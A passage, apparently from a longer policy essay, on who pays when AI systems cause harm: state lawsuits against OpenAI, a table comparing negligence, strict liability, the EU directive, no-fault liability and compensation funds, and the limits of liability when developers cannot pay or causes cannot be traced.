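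The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000, though the court could count them differently. The ordered changes and the loss of profits could matter far more than the penalties.

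Florida took a different approach when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence and strict liability, and that it wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The case may therefore let courts apply these traditional rules to AI more directly.

### Who pays when nobody can trace the cause

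The table compares who would usually bear the cost if an AI system that has learned from use injures someone and nobody can establish which update or experience caused the injury.

| Rule | What the victim must show | Who usually bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | The victim |
| Strict liability for defects | A defect that caused the harm | The victim, unless the malfunction is obvious |
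| The EU's new directive | Where proof is too difficult, that a defect or its link to the harm is likely | The manufacturer, if the directive covers the harm |
| Liability for all harm, with or without a defect | That the system caused the harm | The developer |
| A compensation fund | A kind of harm that the fund covers | Everyone who pays into the fund |

The EU's directive protects victims better than ordinary negligence law because it doesn't require them to find the update that caused the fault. A patient could show that the scanner missed an obvious bleed without knowing what the software had learned or when. But even under the rule most favorable to victims, they first have to connect their injury to an AI system.

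Making developers pay for all harm would avoid arguments about whether a system was defective, but they would also pay when it was as safe as anyone could expect. A scanner that finds more tumours than any doctor will still miss some. If its maker had to compensate every patient whose tumour it missed, the maker might withdraw the scanner, and doctors would then miss more tumours than it did.

None of the liability rules works well if the developer can't pay. Suppose a faulty update costs a million people $10,000 each, or $10 billion in total, and the developer has $2 billion in assets and insurance. Even if every victim wins in court, they receive an average of 20 cents for each dollar they lost. The directive doesn't let a contract or a national law limit a company's liability to victims, but this doesn't increase the amount the company can pay. Victims can also claim against other companies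 liable for the same product, such as its importer, but those companies may have even less.

Article 8(5) allows but doesn't require member states to compensate victims through special funds, preferably without public money. If 20 developers each paid $50 million a year into a fund, it would take ten years to collect $10 billion, and a disaster might happen in the first year. A fund also weakens the incentive to be careful unless more dangerous developers pay more. To set fair contributions, its managers would need the risk estimates that insurers lack.

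Economists usually favour safety rules over liability for harms that are too large to pay for or too hard to trace. A rule that requires staged releases or saved versions applies to a company with $40 million as much as to one with $40 billion, and doesn't depend on a victim winning in court. Liability encourages developers to use what they know about their systems, which is usually more than regulators know. But with systems that keep learning after release, neither may know enough. A regulator can require precautions only against dangers that somebody has thought of, so victims of a new kind of harm will still need a way to claim compensation.
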